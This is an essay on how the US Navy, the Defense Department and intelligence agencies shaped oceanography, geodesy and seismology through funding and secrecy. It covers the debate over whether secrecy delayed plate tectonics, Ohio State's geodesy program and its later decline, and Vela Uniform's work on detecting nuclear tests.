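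Henry Stommel of Woods Hole and the physicist Arnold Arons proposed a model of the deep ocean that helps to explain why the thermocline lasts:

1. Near the poles, water becomes cold and dense enough to sink, but only in a few places.
2. It spreads through the deep parts of the oceans.
3. It then rises very slowly almost everywhere else. The rising cold water balances the heat mixing down from above, and this holds the thermocline in place.
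4. Because the Earth rotates, the rising deep water also drifts toward the poles, back toward where it sank. Narrow currents along the western edges of the oceans must therefore carry the new cold water away from the poles.

In their review of *Science on a Mission*, the philosophers Watkins and Ohnesorge (2023) report Oreskes's conclusion that the Navy drew attention to something "just about everyone else had ignored". A problem with a device, sonar, helped produce a general theory of how the deep ocean moves, whereas Forman had complained that military money turned physicists toward devices.

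### The revolt at Woods Hole

Stommel also helped lead a revolt at Woods Hole against the Navy's influence. The rebels thought the institution was drifting away from the basic science it was founded to do. Its managers presented the Navy connection as modern and pragmatic.

According to Jouvenet, the rebels objected to how their work was organized as much as to particular projects. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had insisted that each person know everything needed for the job and nothing else. Oceanographers who followed that rule would miss discoveries they were not looking for. The rebels wanted to understand the ocean's physics, chemistry and biology together, and they thought assigned missions made this harder.

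The episode shows that some of the best-placed people in the field felt the pressure at the time, so Oreskes did not invent it in hindsight. It is weaker evidence that the research suffered, because Stommel did some of the most admired theoretical work of the period at an institution he thought was losing its way.

### *Alvin* and the neglect of marine life

*Alvin* is a small submersible that the Navy paid for and Woods Hole has operated since the 1960s. The Navy wanted to salvage lost equipment, rescue submariners and learn how the deep sea floor affects sound. Oreskes argues that popular histories get this backwards when they describe *Alvin* as a vehicle for scientific curiosity, built to look for hot springs on the sea floor. In January 1966 an American bomber collided with another aircraft over Spain, and a hydrogen bomb fell into the Mediterranean. *Alvin* helped recover the bomb 80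 days later from a depth of 870 meters. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, oceanographers could not use the vessel for basic research during its first three years, and had not shown much interest in doing so.

In the 1970s scientists took *Alvin*, a submersible built by the Navy, to the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, an underwater mountain range west of the Azores, in a joint expedition with the French. They saw fresh volcanic debris and landslides where many had imagined a calm, lifeless plain. Later dives found hot springs surrounded by animals that live without sunlight. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* notes that these discoveries came after agencies other than the Navy had begun to pay for dives. This civilian money let biologists use a vessel they needed for their work.

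In Oreskes's best-known example of lost research, the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed in 1965 to use *Alvin* to look for giant squid, and the Navy refused. Japanese scientists took the first pictures of a live one in the deep sea in 2004. *Alvin* might have found nothing, so the refusal may not have delayed those pictures. Every funder also turns down most of what it could pay for, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the Navy held back research.

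For decades oceanographers learned a great deal about how sound moves through the sea but almost nothing about how it affects animals. This ignorance hurt them when Navy money declined and they looked for a new purpose in climate research. They proposed to measure the ocean's temperature with sound, which travels faster in warmer water. A pulse takes about 56 minutes to cross 5,000 kilometers of ocean, and it arrives about a tenth of a second earlier if the water along its path has warmed by 0.01°C. Marine biologists and members of the public feared that the pulses would harm whales. The oceanographers dismissed the objections as emotional, had little evidence to answer them, and lost in a California court.

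The Navy was only one reason that biologists and oceanographers worked apart. In the late 1950s the National Science Foundation's biology division declined to help plan a large new ship for Woods Hole, according to *50 Years of Ocean Discovery*, and biologists at the foundation were convinced they needed separate marine facilities.

Oreskes makes a similar argument about climate. She thinks oceanographers could have made it a central subject at any time from the 1950s to the 1970s. Roger Revelle, the director of Scripps, did publish on carbon dioxide in 1957, and Charles Keeling, also at Scripps, began measuring it in the air the next year, but they were exceptions. A field with more than one large patron would probably have had more researchers working on climate.

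### What the Navy kept secret

The Navy restricted the measurements that submariners could use most directly. John Lyman, a former head of the oceanography division of the Navy's Hydrographic Office, described the 1950s policy in a 1972 memo that Korgen (1995) printed in *A Voice from the Past*. The Navy withheld detailed depths "from friend and foe alike", along with the accompanying gravity and magnetic measurements.

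Only people with a security clearance and a need to know could see the data, and only American citizens could get clearance. This excluded foreign scientists and most American geologists, who had no reason to apply. An oceanographer at Lamont could measure ocean depths on a Navy-funded voyage but be unable to show the measurements to a geologist in the next building. Some scientists called the policy "the Navy's Iron Curtain", Oreskes told a 2018 conference (Live Science, *US Navy's Secrecy Likely Stalled Ocean Science Progress for Decades*). Oceanographers argued for releasing more data and proposed ways to weigh the scientific benefit of release against the military benefit of secrecy.

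Even the secret data were coarse by modern standards. An echo sounder of the time sent down a single pulse that spread as it descended, covering a patch of seafloor a third to a half as wide as the water was deep, according to Mayer's *The Quest to Map the Global Ocean*. In water 4,000 meters deep, each reading gave only the depth of the shallowest point in a patch 1.3 to 2 kilometers wide. Sonars that measure hundreds of narrow patches at once were developed from classified military systems and reached civilian scientists decades later.

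### How mappers blurred the sea floor

In 1957, Marie Tharp and Bruce Heezen of Lamont published their map of the North Atlantic, the first full map of an ocean floor. A normal map would have used contour lines, which join points of equal depth. Anyone can read depths and positions off such a map, so the Navy would have classified it. Doel, Levin and Marker (2006), in *Extending modern cartography to the ocean depths*, call new contour maps of the ocean floor "born classified".

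Tharp and Heezen instead published a physiographic diagram, which is a drawing of the mountains and valleys as if seen from above and slightly to one side. It shows the rough shape of the ridge that runs down the middle of the Atlantic, but a submarine's navigator could not use it to find the depth at a given point. Oceanographers also "degraded" classified data by presenting them at a coarser resolution, so that readers saw the large features but not the measurements behind them.

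Secrecy was one of several reasons for drawing the seafloor instead of mapping it with exact contours. Harley notes in *Mapping the Deep* (2025) that research ships mostly sailed in straight lines and left wide gaps between them. Tharp filled these in using her training as a geologist. A drawing suited such guesswork better than exact contours and was easier for people outside the field to understand. The Navy also provided only part of the support. Doel and colleagues found that the map depended heavily on Bell Labs, which was helping to lay the first telephone cables across the Atlantic.

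Ronald Mason of Scripps used subtraction to get magnetic data past the censors. In 1955 the Navy was paying for the Coast and Geodetic Survey ship *Pioneer* to chart the sea floor off California. Revelle wanted the ship to tow Mason's magnetometer, which measures magnetic field strength. The Navy first refused, because slowing down to handle the cable would delay an urgent survey. Revelle then persuaded Lyman, who persuaded the officer in charge. The officer agreed on the condition that the captain could cut the cable and abandon the instrument whenever it got in the way.

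The magnetometer readings were secret, so Mason subtracted the average field and published only the difference. For a reading of 50,300 units where the average was 50,000, he would have published 300. This difference "somehow was felt not to be classified", Lyman wrote. It turned out to be the important part of the data, because Mason's 1958 paper used it to show long magnetic stripes on the sea floor that nobody could explain.

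By the late 1960s the Navy was paying for charts that it meant to share. Scripps began a contract in 1967 to map the North Pacific, and *Pacific Sea Floor Mapping* (2015), a reposted report on the project, describes printed atlases for both scientists and the Navy.

### Did secrecy delay plate tectonics?

In the older view, the Navy's expeditions made plate tectonics possible. Friedman recounts that Harry Hess, a Princeton geologist who commanded a transport ship in the Pacific during the war, kept its echo sounder running and discovered 160 flat-topped underwater mountains. The Navy later funded the voyages that provided depth measurements for Tharp's map and paid for the ship used to find the stripes.

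Oreskes argues almost the opposite. In a lecture at the Royal Institution in London on May 12, 2025, she said that the major pieces of plate tectonics were in place in the 1930s and that military secrecy delayed the theory for three decades, according to the Institute of Historical Research's *Rethinking the origins of plate tectonics* (2025). At the 2018 conference she had pointed out that Hess's work in the 1960s was nearly identical to his work in 1938. Her book argues that an observation becomes an accepted fact only when scientists can discuss it, and that secrecy kept geologists, who were better placed than oceanographers to interpret the sea floor, out of the discussion.

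The geologist John Milsom replied on his website that the key data did not exist in the 1930s. The Navy had no depth measurements good enough to establish the theory, and nobody had an instrument that could have found the stripes. Milsom is more interested in why so many geologists in the northern hemisphere rejected the idea that continents move for so long. He also says that Oreskes lacks a "feel" for the period because she was not there, which is a poor argument against a historian who works from archives.

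The dates help to sort out these claims. Most of those below come from Milsom's second article on the subject.

| Year | Step toward the theory | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Kiyoo Wadati maps sloping zones of deep earthquakes near Japan | Earthquake records, published |
| 1949 | Hugo Benioff describes such zones near South America and Tonga | Earthquake records, published |
| 1952 | Tharp notices a rift valley along the Mid-Atlantic Ridge | Depth data, restricted in detail; map published in 1957 |
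| 1956 | Keith Runcorn argues that Europe and North America were once joined | Magnetism of old rocks, published |
| 1958 | Mason publishes the magnetic stripes | Navy-funded survey, partly secret |
| 1961–62 | Robert Dietz and Hess propose that the sea floor spreads | Published papers |
| 1963 | Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explain the stripes | Published paper |

Vine and Matthews combined the last two ideas. Molten rock rises at a mid-ocean ridge, hardens, and records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. Newer rock then pushes it aside. The field reverses from time to time, so the sea floor on either side of the ridge has stripes magnetized in alternating directions. Most geologists accepted the theory within a few years.

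Secrecy cannot explain a delay of three decades. The Second World War stopped much of the work of the 1930s. *An Evidentiary and Epistemic Shift*, a chapter from an earlier book by Oreskes, describes how delegates to a 1939 congress in Washington, which was to discuss the ocean basins, turned back mid-voyage when Germany invaded Poland. After the war, geologists ignored evidence that anyone could read. Runcorn's paper had little effect, although it appeared in an obscure journal. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley independently explained the stripes in 1963, but could not publish his explanation because journal reviewers rejected it (Copeland, 2025).

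Access to data was not enough either. Heezen had some of the best depth data in the world and thought they supported the theory that the Earth was expanding. At Scripps, magnetic records lay covered in dust until Vine visited in the winter of 1966–67, according to High Country News' *Drifters and the introduction of plate tectonics*. Oreskes could answer that this is what happens when too few people see the data. But she also says that published British research prompted Hess to return to his old ideas, which suggests that he had mainly lacked a reason to take them seriously again.

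A shorter delay, of a few years, is more plausible, though nobody can measure it. Tharp saw the rift in 1952, and the public saw it in 1957. Secrecy may account for some of those five years, along with the work of drawing the map and colleagues' reluctance to believe a woman. More geologists might also have taken an interest in the sea floor if they had had access to proper contour maps.

The older view is also only partly right. The Navy had nothing to do with Wadati's work on earthquakes or Runcorn's work on rocks. Milsom is correct that Revelle paid for the magnetic measurements out of his own research budget, but Lyman's memo shows that the Navy paid for the ship. That money made it possible to discover the magnetic stripes, although the Navy's priorities nearly prevented the discovery.

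### Six kinds of influence

Watkins and Ohnesorge draw from the book six ways in which a dominant funder can affect a science:

| What the funder can influence | Example from oceanography |
|---|---|
| Which questions scientists pursue | Underwater sound received more attention than marine life |
| How they think about their subject | Stommel came to see the thermocline as central to the deep ocean |
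| Who can see the data | Geologists without clearance could not study detailed depths |
| Which instruments they build | *Alvin* met the Navy's needs before those of biologists |
| Which policies they support | A senior figure at Woods Hole promoted burying nuclear waste in the seabed |
| How they describe their own work | Histories of *Alvin* played down the Navy's part |

Only the control of data involves secrecy, and the nuclear waste case was not about the Navy. Charles Hollister of Woods Hole disputed or disregarded evidence that the seabed might be unsafe for the waste. If the plan had gone ahead, it would presumably have brought government money for his research.

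### Why scientists' own accounts are weak evidence

Many oceanographers said the Navy had left them alone. In 1985 an official of the sea grant program at Texas A&M told the Los Angeles Times that the Navy had traditionally been very liberal in supporting basic research, whether or not it had a direct military use. Scientists used to joke that they painted their projects blue, meaning they pretended ordinary research had military value to get Navy money. If this was true, the Navy was paying for work that scientists would have chosen anyway.

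Oreskes thinks oceanographers more often did work the Navy needed and later described it as pure science. Some may have wanted to seem trustworthy or independent, and others may have deceived themselves. Many also shared the Navy's anticommunism, so its priorities seemed natural to them and they did not feel steered.

Scientists can describe the Navy's influence honestly and still be wrong about it. Suppose 100 young oceanographers choose their subjects freely, 50 in underwater sound and 50 in marine biology, and the Navy funds 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. All 50 who get grants can truthfully say that nobody told them what to study. But four-fifths of them work on sound, and most of the 50 who were turned down, and who might complain, have left the field. Scientists also can't easily report the proposals they never thought of writing.

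Complaints call for the same caution. In his 1959 letter, Fye wrote that ties to military projects had "invariably influenced to some degree the direction of the research". Oreskes ends her book with this letter, but Fye was asking a civilian agency for money, which gave him a good reason to make that claim. Lists of the proposals that the Navy accepted and refused would be better evidence than either kind of testimony, because they would show what the Navy wanted without relying on anyone's opinion.

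## Geodesy: a field built by secret programs and then dropped

By the 1970s oceanographers could get funding from the National Science Foundation as well as the Navy. American geodesists, who measure the Earth's shape and gravity, had no second funder that large. From 1947 military and intelligence agencies paid for nearly all of the leading American geodesy program, at Ohio State University. In the early 1990s the Defense Department withdrew most of its support for university geodesy.

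### Why a missile needs geodesy

A missile can follow its planned path and still miss if the map puts the target in the wrong place. In the Second World War, each country used maps based on its own survey network. Surveyors measured the North American network outward from a single point at Meades Ranch, Kansas. They could not extend their chains of measurements across an ocean, so nobody knew exactly how far apart the continents were.

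Geodesists also had to work out which way is down. For calculations, mapmakers treat the Earth as a smooth, slightly flattened ball called an ellipsoid. But the Earth's mass is uneven, so gravity varies from place to place. If seawater could flow through channels under the continents, its surface would rise and dip tens of meters above and below the ellipsoid. This surface is the geoid, and geodesists measure heights from it. A weighted string hangs at right angles to the geoid, not to the ellipsoid, and the small angle between the two directions is called the deflection of the vertical.

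Suppose surveyors find a target's position by measuring the angles of stars from the vertical, and the vertical there is deflected by 10 seconds of arc, or 1/360 of a degree. One degree on the Earth's surface is about 111 kilometers, so if the surveyors don't correct for the deflection, their map puts the target about 310 meters from its true position. If the maps of the two continents are also misaligned by 200 meters in the same direction, a perfectly guided missile will miss by about 510 meters. A miss that size hardly matters in an attack on a city, but a buried missile silo might survive it. A deflection at the launch site adds a further error, because the guidance system uses the local vertical to work out which way the missile is pointing.

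By 1849 the British mathematician George Stokes had a formula for calculating the geoid, but it required gravity measurements from all over the world, and nobody could measure gravity reliably at sea. In the 1920s the Dutch geodesist Felix Vening Meinesz solved that problem with a set of pendulums that worked in submarines. Geodesists then needed funding to measure gravity worldwide.

### The institute Ohio State had turned down

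*Crossing the Olentangy River* (Cloud, 2000) is the main history of the Ohio State group. In about 1937, three civil engineering professors proposed an international institute for geodesy and mapmaking. Several European countries had training centers in these subjects, but the western hemisphere had none. The university did not adopt the plan.

One of the three, George Harding, spent the war in military mapping and returned with good connections in intelligence. In 1947 the three opened the Mapping and Charting Research Laboratory in one of the university's wartime buildings. The founding contract, with the Army Air Forces in nearby Dayton, was secret.

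Some of the early work probably used captured documents. An American Army team had shipped 90 tons of German maps, survey data and equipment to Washington, according to Cloud's *American Cartographic Transformations during the Cold War*. The shipment included German and Russian surveys across Eurasia. Nicholas Bobrovnikoff, a Russian émigré who taught astrophysics at Ohio State, took leave to study Russian material for the laboratory. When the leave ran out, Harding hired him full time. This reduced teaching slightly, but the laboratory later brought far more people into geodesy than it took away from teaching.

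The laboratory also sent teams to observe the solar eclipse of May 1948. Astronomers can calculate how the Moon's shadow crosses the Earth, so observers with accurate clocks can work out the distance between two places by timing when the shadow reaches each one. An Air Force report said that measuring the distance from Asia to the Aleutian Islands would be very useful for firing long-range missiles.

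Once the laboratory was earning money, the university changed its mind about teaching geodesy. In November 1950 its trustees approved an institute, which together with the laboratory became the first place in the western hemisphere to award graduate degrees in the subject. By early 1952 the laboratory had brought in more than $1.2 million. In 1956 the geodesists warned the university's president that borrowed military instruments worth $90,000 would go unused without more space, and they got the space. By comparison, the geography department had valued everything it owned in 1953, including its furniture, at $16,265.

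Harding recruited Weikko Heiskanen, a Finn. Colleagues considered Heiskanen and Vening Meinesz the two greatest living geodesists. Cloud considers the Columbus group the most important in the world from about 1950 to 1970. He thinks every significant geodesist from the Western bloc probably spent time in Columbus during the 1950s.

### How the geodesists hid the purpose of their work

In 1951 the group asked the Air Force for $150,000 a year for three years to collect gravity measurements from around the world and calculate the geoid. The Air Force wanted a smaller, classified project. It was mainly interested in deflections of the vertical east of a line from Leningrad through Moscow to Stalingrad.

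The geodesists objected to the secrecy but not to the job. They needed data from foreign scientists, who were unlikely to help a classified American project. So they suggested leaving the line out of the contract. Reports on large areas could then be open even if they covered Soviet territory, and the Air Force would classify only those that singled out the places it cared about most. The Air Force agreed in March 1953 and added $60,000 to the first year's budget. The new contract specified deflections in areas "designated by the Project Officer".

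Heiskanen's group could therefore publish far more than the original terms would have allowed. Oceanographers blurred their restricted sea-floor data before publishing, but the geodesists could often publish their measurements unaltered, because the Air Force's purpose was secret rather than the measurements themselves. Foreign colleagues who contributed data could not learn from the contract that they were helping to aim missiles.

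Government mapmakers later made a similar separation. According to Cloud's second article, cameras and satellites became increasingly secret, while the methods for turning their pictures into maps stayed largely open. The agencies could print an ordinary public map from secret photographs, and readers could not tell where the information came from.

### CORONA and the World Geodetic System

The CIA secretly ran CORONA, the first American series of spy satellites, from 1958 to 1972, and Ohio State supplied some of the expertise. Frederick Doyle, who taught there in the 1950s, wanted mapmakers to analyze overlapping photographs by pure calculation instead of with mechanical instruments. In principle, they could then find the exact position of any place in the world from pictures alone.

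Doyle resigned in early 1960 after clashing with Heiskanen, and the next year became chief scientist at Autometric, a CIA contractor that worked on CORONA's mapping cameras. Its role was secret until the government declassified the program in 1995. Universities had lost one of their best specialists to secret work, and for more than 30 years outsiders could not judge what he had achieved at Autometric.

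Students could also do research on secret equipment without saying so. In 1972 an Army major, Alfred Devereaux, earned a doctorate at Ohio State for a public dissertation on mapping with a "hypothetical" camera system. Cloud recognized the system as a simplified version of the cameras on CORONA.

To use such pictures for targeting, the military needed a single coordinate system for the whole Earth. The Army, Navy and Air Force produced the first joint version, the World Geodetic System of 1960, from gravity measurements, star observations and radio surveys, according to NOAA's *The World Geodetic System*.

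Satellites soon gave geodesists much better data. In 1957 physicists at Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory noticed that the frequency of Sputnik's radio signal shifted as the satellite passed overhead, and that they could calculate its orbit from the shift. A colleague realized that someone who already knew a satellite's orbit could use the signal to find their own position. The Navy built a navigation system on this principle. Geodesists had to know the Earth's gravity to predict the orbits accurately, and they could learn more about it by watching how the orbits changed.

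The 1972 version of the World Geodetic System combined these satellite measurements with data from the ground. CORONA contributed to it, and analysts used the system to locate the targets in CORONA's photographs. It was the single worldwide system Heiskanen had wanted, but it came largely from military satellite programs rather than the gravity surveys he had championed.

By then university geodesists had lost much of their influence over what stayed secret. In the early 1950s they had rewritten an Air Force contract, but in the 1960s the Defense Department alone decided what to release from its part of ANNA, a geodetic satellite that NASA and the armed services shared. NASA could publish its own results.

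### What satellites did to isostasy

In the 1850s, surveyors in India found that the Himalayas pulled their plumb lines aside less than such large mountains should have. Geophysicists came to believe that lighter rock underneath made up for the mountains' extra mass, so that the rock above a certain depth weighs about the same everywhere. They called this balance isostasy, and Heiskanen's method of calculating the geoid relied on it.

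From 1958, the orbits of satellites such as Vanguard revealed broad variations in gravity that should not exist if the whole Earth were in isostatic balance. Some force inside the Earth had to be holding up the extra mass. Geodesists had to stop assuming that isostasy held closely enough across whole continents and oceans to base a global geoid on it. Geologists still use isostasy to help explain why mountain ranges stand high, so Cloud's phrase "the fall of isostasy" is too strong.

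Heiskanen's interests changed too. In a 1965 summary of his career, he listed isostasy and the inner structure of the Earth as former research fields. His current fields included gravity high above the Earth's surface, which mattered for missiles and satellites. It looks as if military money changed what he studied, but he also had a good scientific reason to move on once satellites had undermined his old method.

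### The Defense Department leaves

In 1972, Ohio State's geodesists were already worried about depending on a few sponsors. The vast majority of their 55 graduate students had come from the armed services, the Defense Department or foreign governments. The sponsors allowed only 18 months for a master's degree, which the department considered unrealistic. It also expected them to send fewer students in future.

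Even so, the program recovered. It had 92 graduate students in 1990, according to David Zilkoski, a former director of the National Geodetic Survey, the civilian agency that maintains the country's survey network. Federal agencies were still sending employees there to train, as they had once sent Zilkoski. In 2019 the program had 25 graduate students, and only three were US citizens.

The main account of what happened in between is *America's loss of capacity and international competitiveness in geodesy* (Bevis, Jekeli and colleagues, 2022). It reports that the Defense Department was the largest funder of geodesy research and training around 1990 but had largely withdrawn by 1995. The department also closed its own geodesy research group at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts.

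The withdrawal came at about the time the Pentagon completed GPS, its satellite positioning system, and officials may have thought that geodesists had finished their job. One of the 15 authors remembers a Defense Department geodesist describing a meeting at which generals and admirals saw no military need for positions more accurate than one meter. This account is secondhand, but an official at a Defense Department research funder later told several of the authors, similarly, that geodesists had solved all their important problems long ago.

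The damage took decades to become obvious because geodesists who had already trained stayed in their jobs. Someone hired at 30 in 1988 would not have turned 65 until 2023. By 2022, according to Bevis and colleagues, the number of geodesists with doctorates in the Defense Department was "approaching zero". The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes the Pentagon's maps, had about 2,000 specialists in digital mapping but only two geodesists with doctorates, one of them close to retirement. China had more geodesists with doctorates than the rest of the world combined.

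These authors wanted the government to pay for training and research "on an industrial scale", and most of them had taught geodesy or worked for agencies that needed it. They give no source for the comparison with China. Their count of Defense Department geodesists leaves out the physicists and geophysicists who, they acknowledge, were working on NGA's model of the Earth's gravity. So the agency still had people doing geodesy, though few of them had specialized in it.

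Other evidence supports the broader claim of a decline. NGA's *Magnifying University Science Expertise (MUSE) 2* (2026), a call for grant proposals, says that research and student numbers have "greatly declined" and that agencies are finding it harder to recruit. The National Academies' *Evolving the Geodetic Infrastructure to Meet New Scientific Needs* (2020) recounts that a 2010 National Research Council report, written long before the white paper, recommended more money for geodesy research and education. The endorsement in the National Geospatial Advisory Committee's *Resolution on Geodesy* (2022) adds little independent evidence because it relied on the same white paper.

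### What the government has done since 2022

The first large grants came from a civilian agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the National Geodetic Survey. NOAA's *FY 23 Geospatial Modeling Competition Awards* lists Ohio State, Oregon State, Michigan State and Scripps as the winners. The initial awards came to about $4 million, and Oregon State puts the total at nearly $20 million over five years. Scripps is using part of its share to create a geodesy track for graduate students. Michigan State and two partners planned to open an online master's program in fall 2025, though GPS World reported that one organizer thought the date was optimistic.

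NGA has offered more. Ohio State University leads a group of universities that will train NGA's staff and do research for it, under a contract worth up to $28.5 million in its first three years. In 2025 the agency awarded the University of Houston up to $2.1 million over five years to train geodesists. In February 2026 it offered another $25 million over five years for unclassified university teaching and research in geodesy and related mapping sciences. Universities with little or no experience in geodesy could apply, and the grants were due to start in August. *NGA Seeks Mathematical Gravity Modeling Advancement Partners* (Host, 2026) reported in July that the agency was also looking for outside partners to improve its gravity models.

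Several of the 2022 authors work at universities that received this money. They therefore had something to gain from their warning, though that doesn't make it wrong. It will take years to see whether the grants work, since most students who began a doctorate in 2024 will not finish before 2029.

Meanwhile, civilian agencies have been losing staff. The National Geodetic Survey was down to 135 people in 2025 but needed 210 to 220, according to GoGeomatics' *Reference Systems in Transition*. AIP reports that the National Science Foundation has lost over 30 percent of its jobs since President Trump returned to office, and the US Geological Survey around 20 percent. The figures for these two agencies cover all fields, so they do not show how much either will cut spending on geodesy.

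### Was the problem secrecy or dependence?

The timing of the collapse suggests that the loss of money did much more damage than secrecy. Secrecy kept useful data and methods from outsiders and misled some of the scientists who helped, but it was strictest in the 1960s, when the Ohio State group led the world. The collapse came after 1990, when the government was starting to declassify its old satellite programs.

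The success of GPS cannot explain the collapse by itself either, because Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia could also use GPS and, according to Bevis and colleagues, kept up healthy university programs. Governments are the main funders of geodesy in most of those countries too, so relying on public money was not the mistake. American geodesists were vulnerable because one department paid for so much of their work and no other agency was responsible for replacing that money. The National Science Foundation paid for uses of geodesy, such as measuring earthquakes and glaciers, but has never had a program for geodesy itself. NASA was a major funder of academic geodesy in the 1980s but later spent nearly all its geodesy money internally.

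Secrecy may have made this dependence more dangerous. Cloud argues that once the classified contracts dried up, the Ohio State geodesists suffered for having hidden so much of their work, presumably because few people outside the agencies knew what they had achieved. Bevis and colleagues offer six possible reasons why nobody noticed the decline, but secrecy is not one of them. They think geodesy is easy to overlook because it is built into other technologies and because each agency that needs it leaves the others to pay, both of which could happen in a completely open field.

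The Defense Department's money still helped American geodesy a great deal. Ohio State had refused to start an institute without it, and even in 2019 the university had 25 more graduate students in a dedicated geodesy program than it had before the war. But a field that grows quickly on one agency's money can also lose its teachers quickly, and then it cannot easily expand again. Bevis and colleagues therefore want several agencies to fund geodesy. The field still relies heavily on NGA, whose three programs will provide $55.6 million if it spends up to its limits, almost three times as much as NOAA's.

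## Seismology: a security program that left much of its science open

Geodesists lost most of their university programs when the Defense Department withdrew its support. Seismologists, who study earthquakes and the waves they send through the Earth, fared better with support from the same department. From 1959 it paid for a huge expansion of their field because it wanted to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Seismologists published much of what they found, and the department gave observatories in dozens of countries the instruments to take part in the research. Of the six fields, seismology offers the best argument for state involvement.

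### Why a test ban needed seismologists

In the 1950s, American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout around the world, and both governments began to discuss a ban. Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that American officials wanted a reliable way to detect cheating before they would sign. Explosions in the air or the sea can be detected through sound, radio waves or debris. But in September 1957 the United States set off a small bomb, code-named Rainier, deep enough under the Nevada desert to trap all its debris. Other countries could detect a test like that only from the shaking of the ground.

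About ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce seismic waves as large as Rainier's. A monitoring network would therefore pick up thousands of tremors a year, and someone would have to work out whether a bomb had caused any of them.

In 1958 experts accepted only one method of distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so the first wave should lower the ground at some stations. The method worked badly in practice because the first wave often emerges so gradually from the background noise that nobody can tell which way the ground moved first.

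### The split at Geneva

Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958. They agreed on a plan for a worldwide network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts, although Rainier was still the only underground nuclear test they had data from. Data from American tests that autumn suggested that small explosions would be harder to detect than the experts had thought, and in November 1959 the two sides met again to discuss them.

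The historian Kai-Henrik Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, used the transcripts to show how they disagreed. One dispute was about how strongly an explosion of a given size shakes the ground. Seismologists measure this by magnitude, M, and each whole step up the scale means waves ten times larger. Y is the explosion's yield, or energy, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The two sides drew different lines through data from the same few explosions:

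- American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

A one-kiloton bomb would have a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as large as such a bomb, while the Soviets expected 3,000. The Soviet government wanted a test ban quickly, and its scientists' figures made monitoring look easy.

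The scientists also split along national lines over instruments, statistics and a theory that a bomb in a huge underground cavity would produce much weaker seismic waves. Hans Bethe supported a test ban, but he helped present this theory, which made a ban harder to negotiate. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that American officials had told their scientists to disagree.

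Later measurements gave a magnitude of about 3.92 for a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada, almost exactly halfway between the two formulas. At the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan the figure was about 4.45, so Soviet tests were easier to detect than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. Nobody could have measured the Kazakhstan figure in 1959, because the Soviet Union had not yet tested a nuclear weapon underground.

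Official American estimates were also much too pessimistic. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be impossible to distinguish from five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, it was clear by the early 1970s that the true number was about zero.

### Project Vela Uniform

Early in 1959 James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a panel to find ways to improve detection. Its chairman was Lloyd Berkner, who had warned in 1954 that secrecy could harm science.

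American seismology was then a tiny field. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* describes "a handful of dedicated workers", usually with very little money. At the end of the Second World War, most observatories lacked properly calibrated instruments, so their records were hard to compare. Before 1960 the whole field received about $0.7 million a year in national support. Berkner's panel proposed about $18 million a year, partly to put modern instruments in 100 to 200 existing stations. It also proposed another $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions.

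The Defense Department started the program, called Vela Uniform, in September 1959 and put ARPA in charge. Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, reported that spending rose from $10 million in the first fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million in the next. That money also had to cover prototype detection stations, on-site inspection methods and experimental explosions. *Need for a National Earthquake Research Program*, by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put federal funding for earthquake research alone at about $500,000 in 1958 and almost $30 million by 1961.

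Spending on seismology before 1970 totaled $202 million, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). That is about $20 million a year, so seismologists can't have received anything like $66 million a year for long. Still, Barth writes that government funding for the field grew more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s, and that a small academic discipline became a large enterprise with military and industrial partners.

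### A better way to identify explosions

Seismologists soon found that they could better tell bombs from earthquakes by comparing body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which travel along the outside. Explosions make much weaker surface waves than earthquakes do, partly because an explosion is over almost at once, while a fault can take seconds to slip. In 1963 a group that included researchers at the Lamont observatory compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from explosions of similar strength.

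A seismologist calculates one magnitude from the body waves and another from the surface waves, then checks whether the second is low enough to suggest an explosion. Longshot, an American test in Alaska's Aleutian Islands in 1965, had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude would have had one of about 6.1. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in wave size, so the gap of 2.2 means Longshot's surface waves were about 160 times smaller than the earthquake's would have been. The gap is usually narrower. For tests and earthquakes in Nevada, it averaged 0.8, or a factor of about six.

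Most earthquakes don't need this check, because they happen too deep or too far out to sea to be bombs. Lynn Sykes of Lamont and two colleagues reported in 1983 that depth and location alone identified 90 percent of events with a body-wave magnitude of at least 4.5, and that comparing the two magnitudes identified the rest. Richards and Zavales think that, with some extra stations in Europe and Asia, these methods would have been good enough to police the ban on larger underground tests that negotiators had discussed around 1960.

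The discovery came too late for those negotiations. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

### The standardized network

Vela also paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency, began installing in 1961. According to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, the network started with 123 stations, mostly at institutions that already did seismology or seemed likely to take it up.

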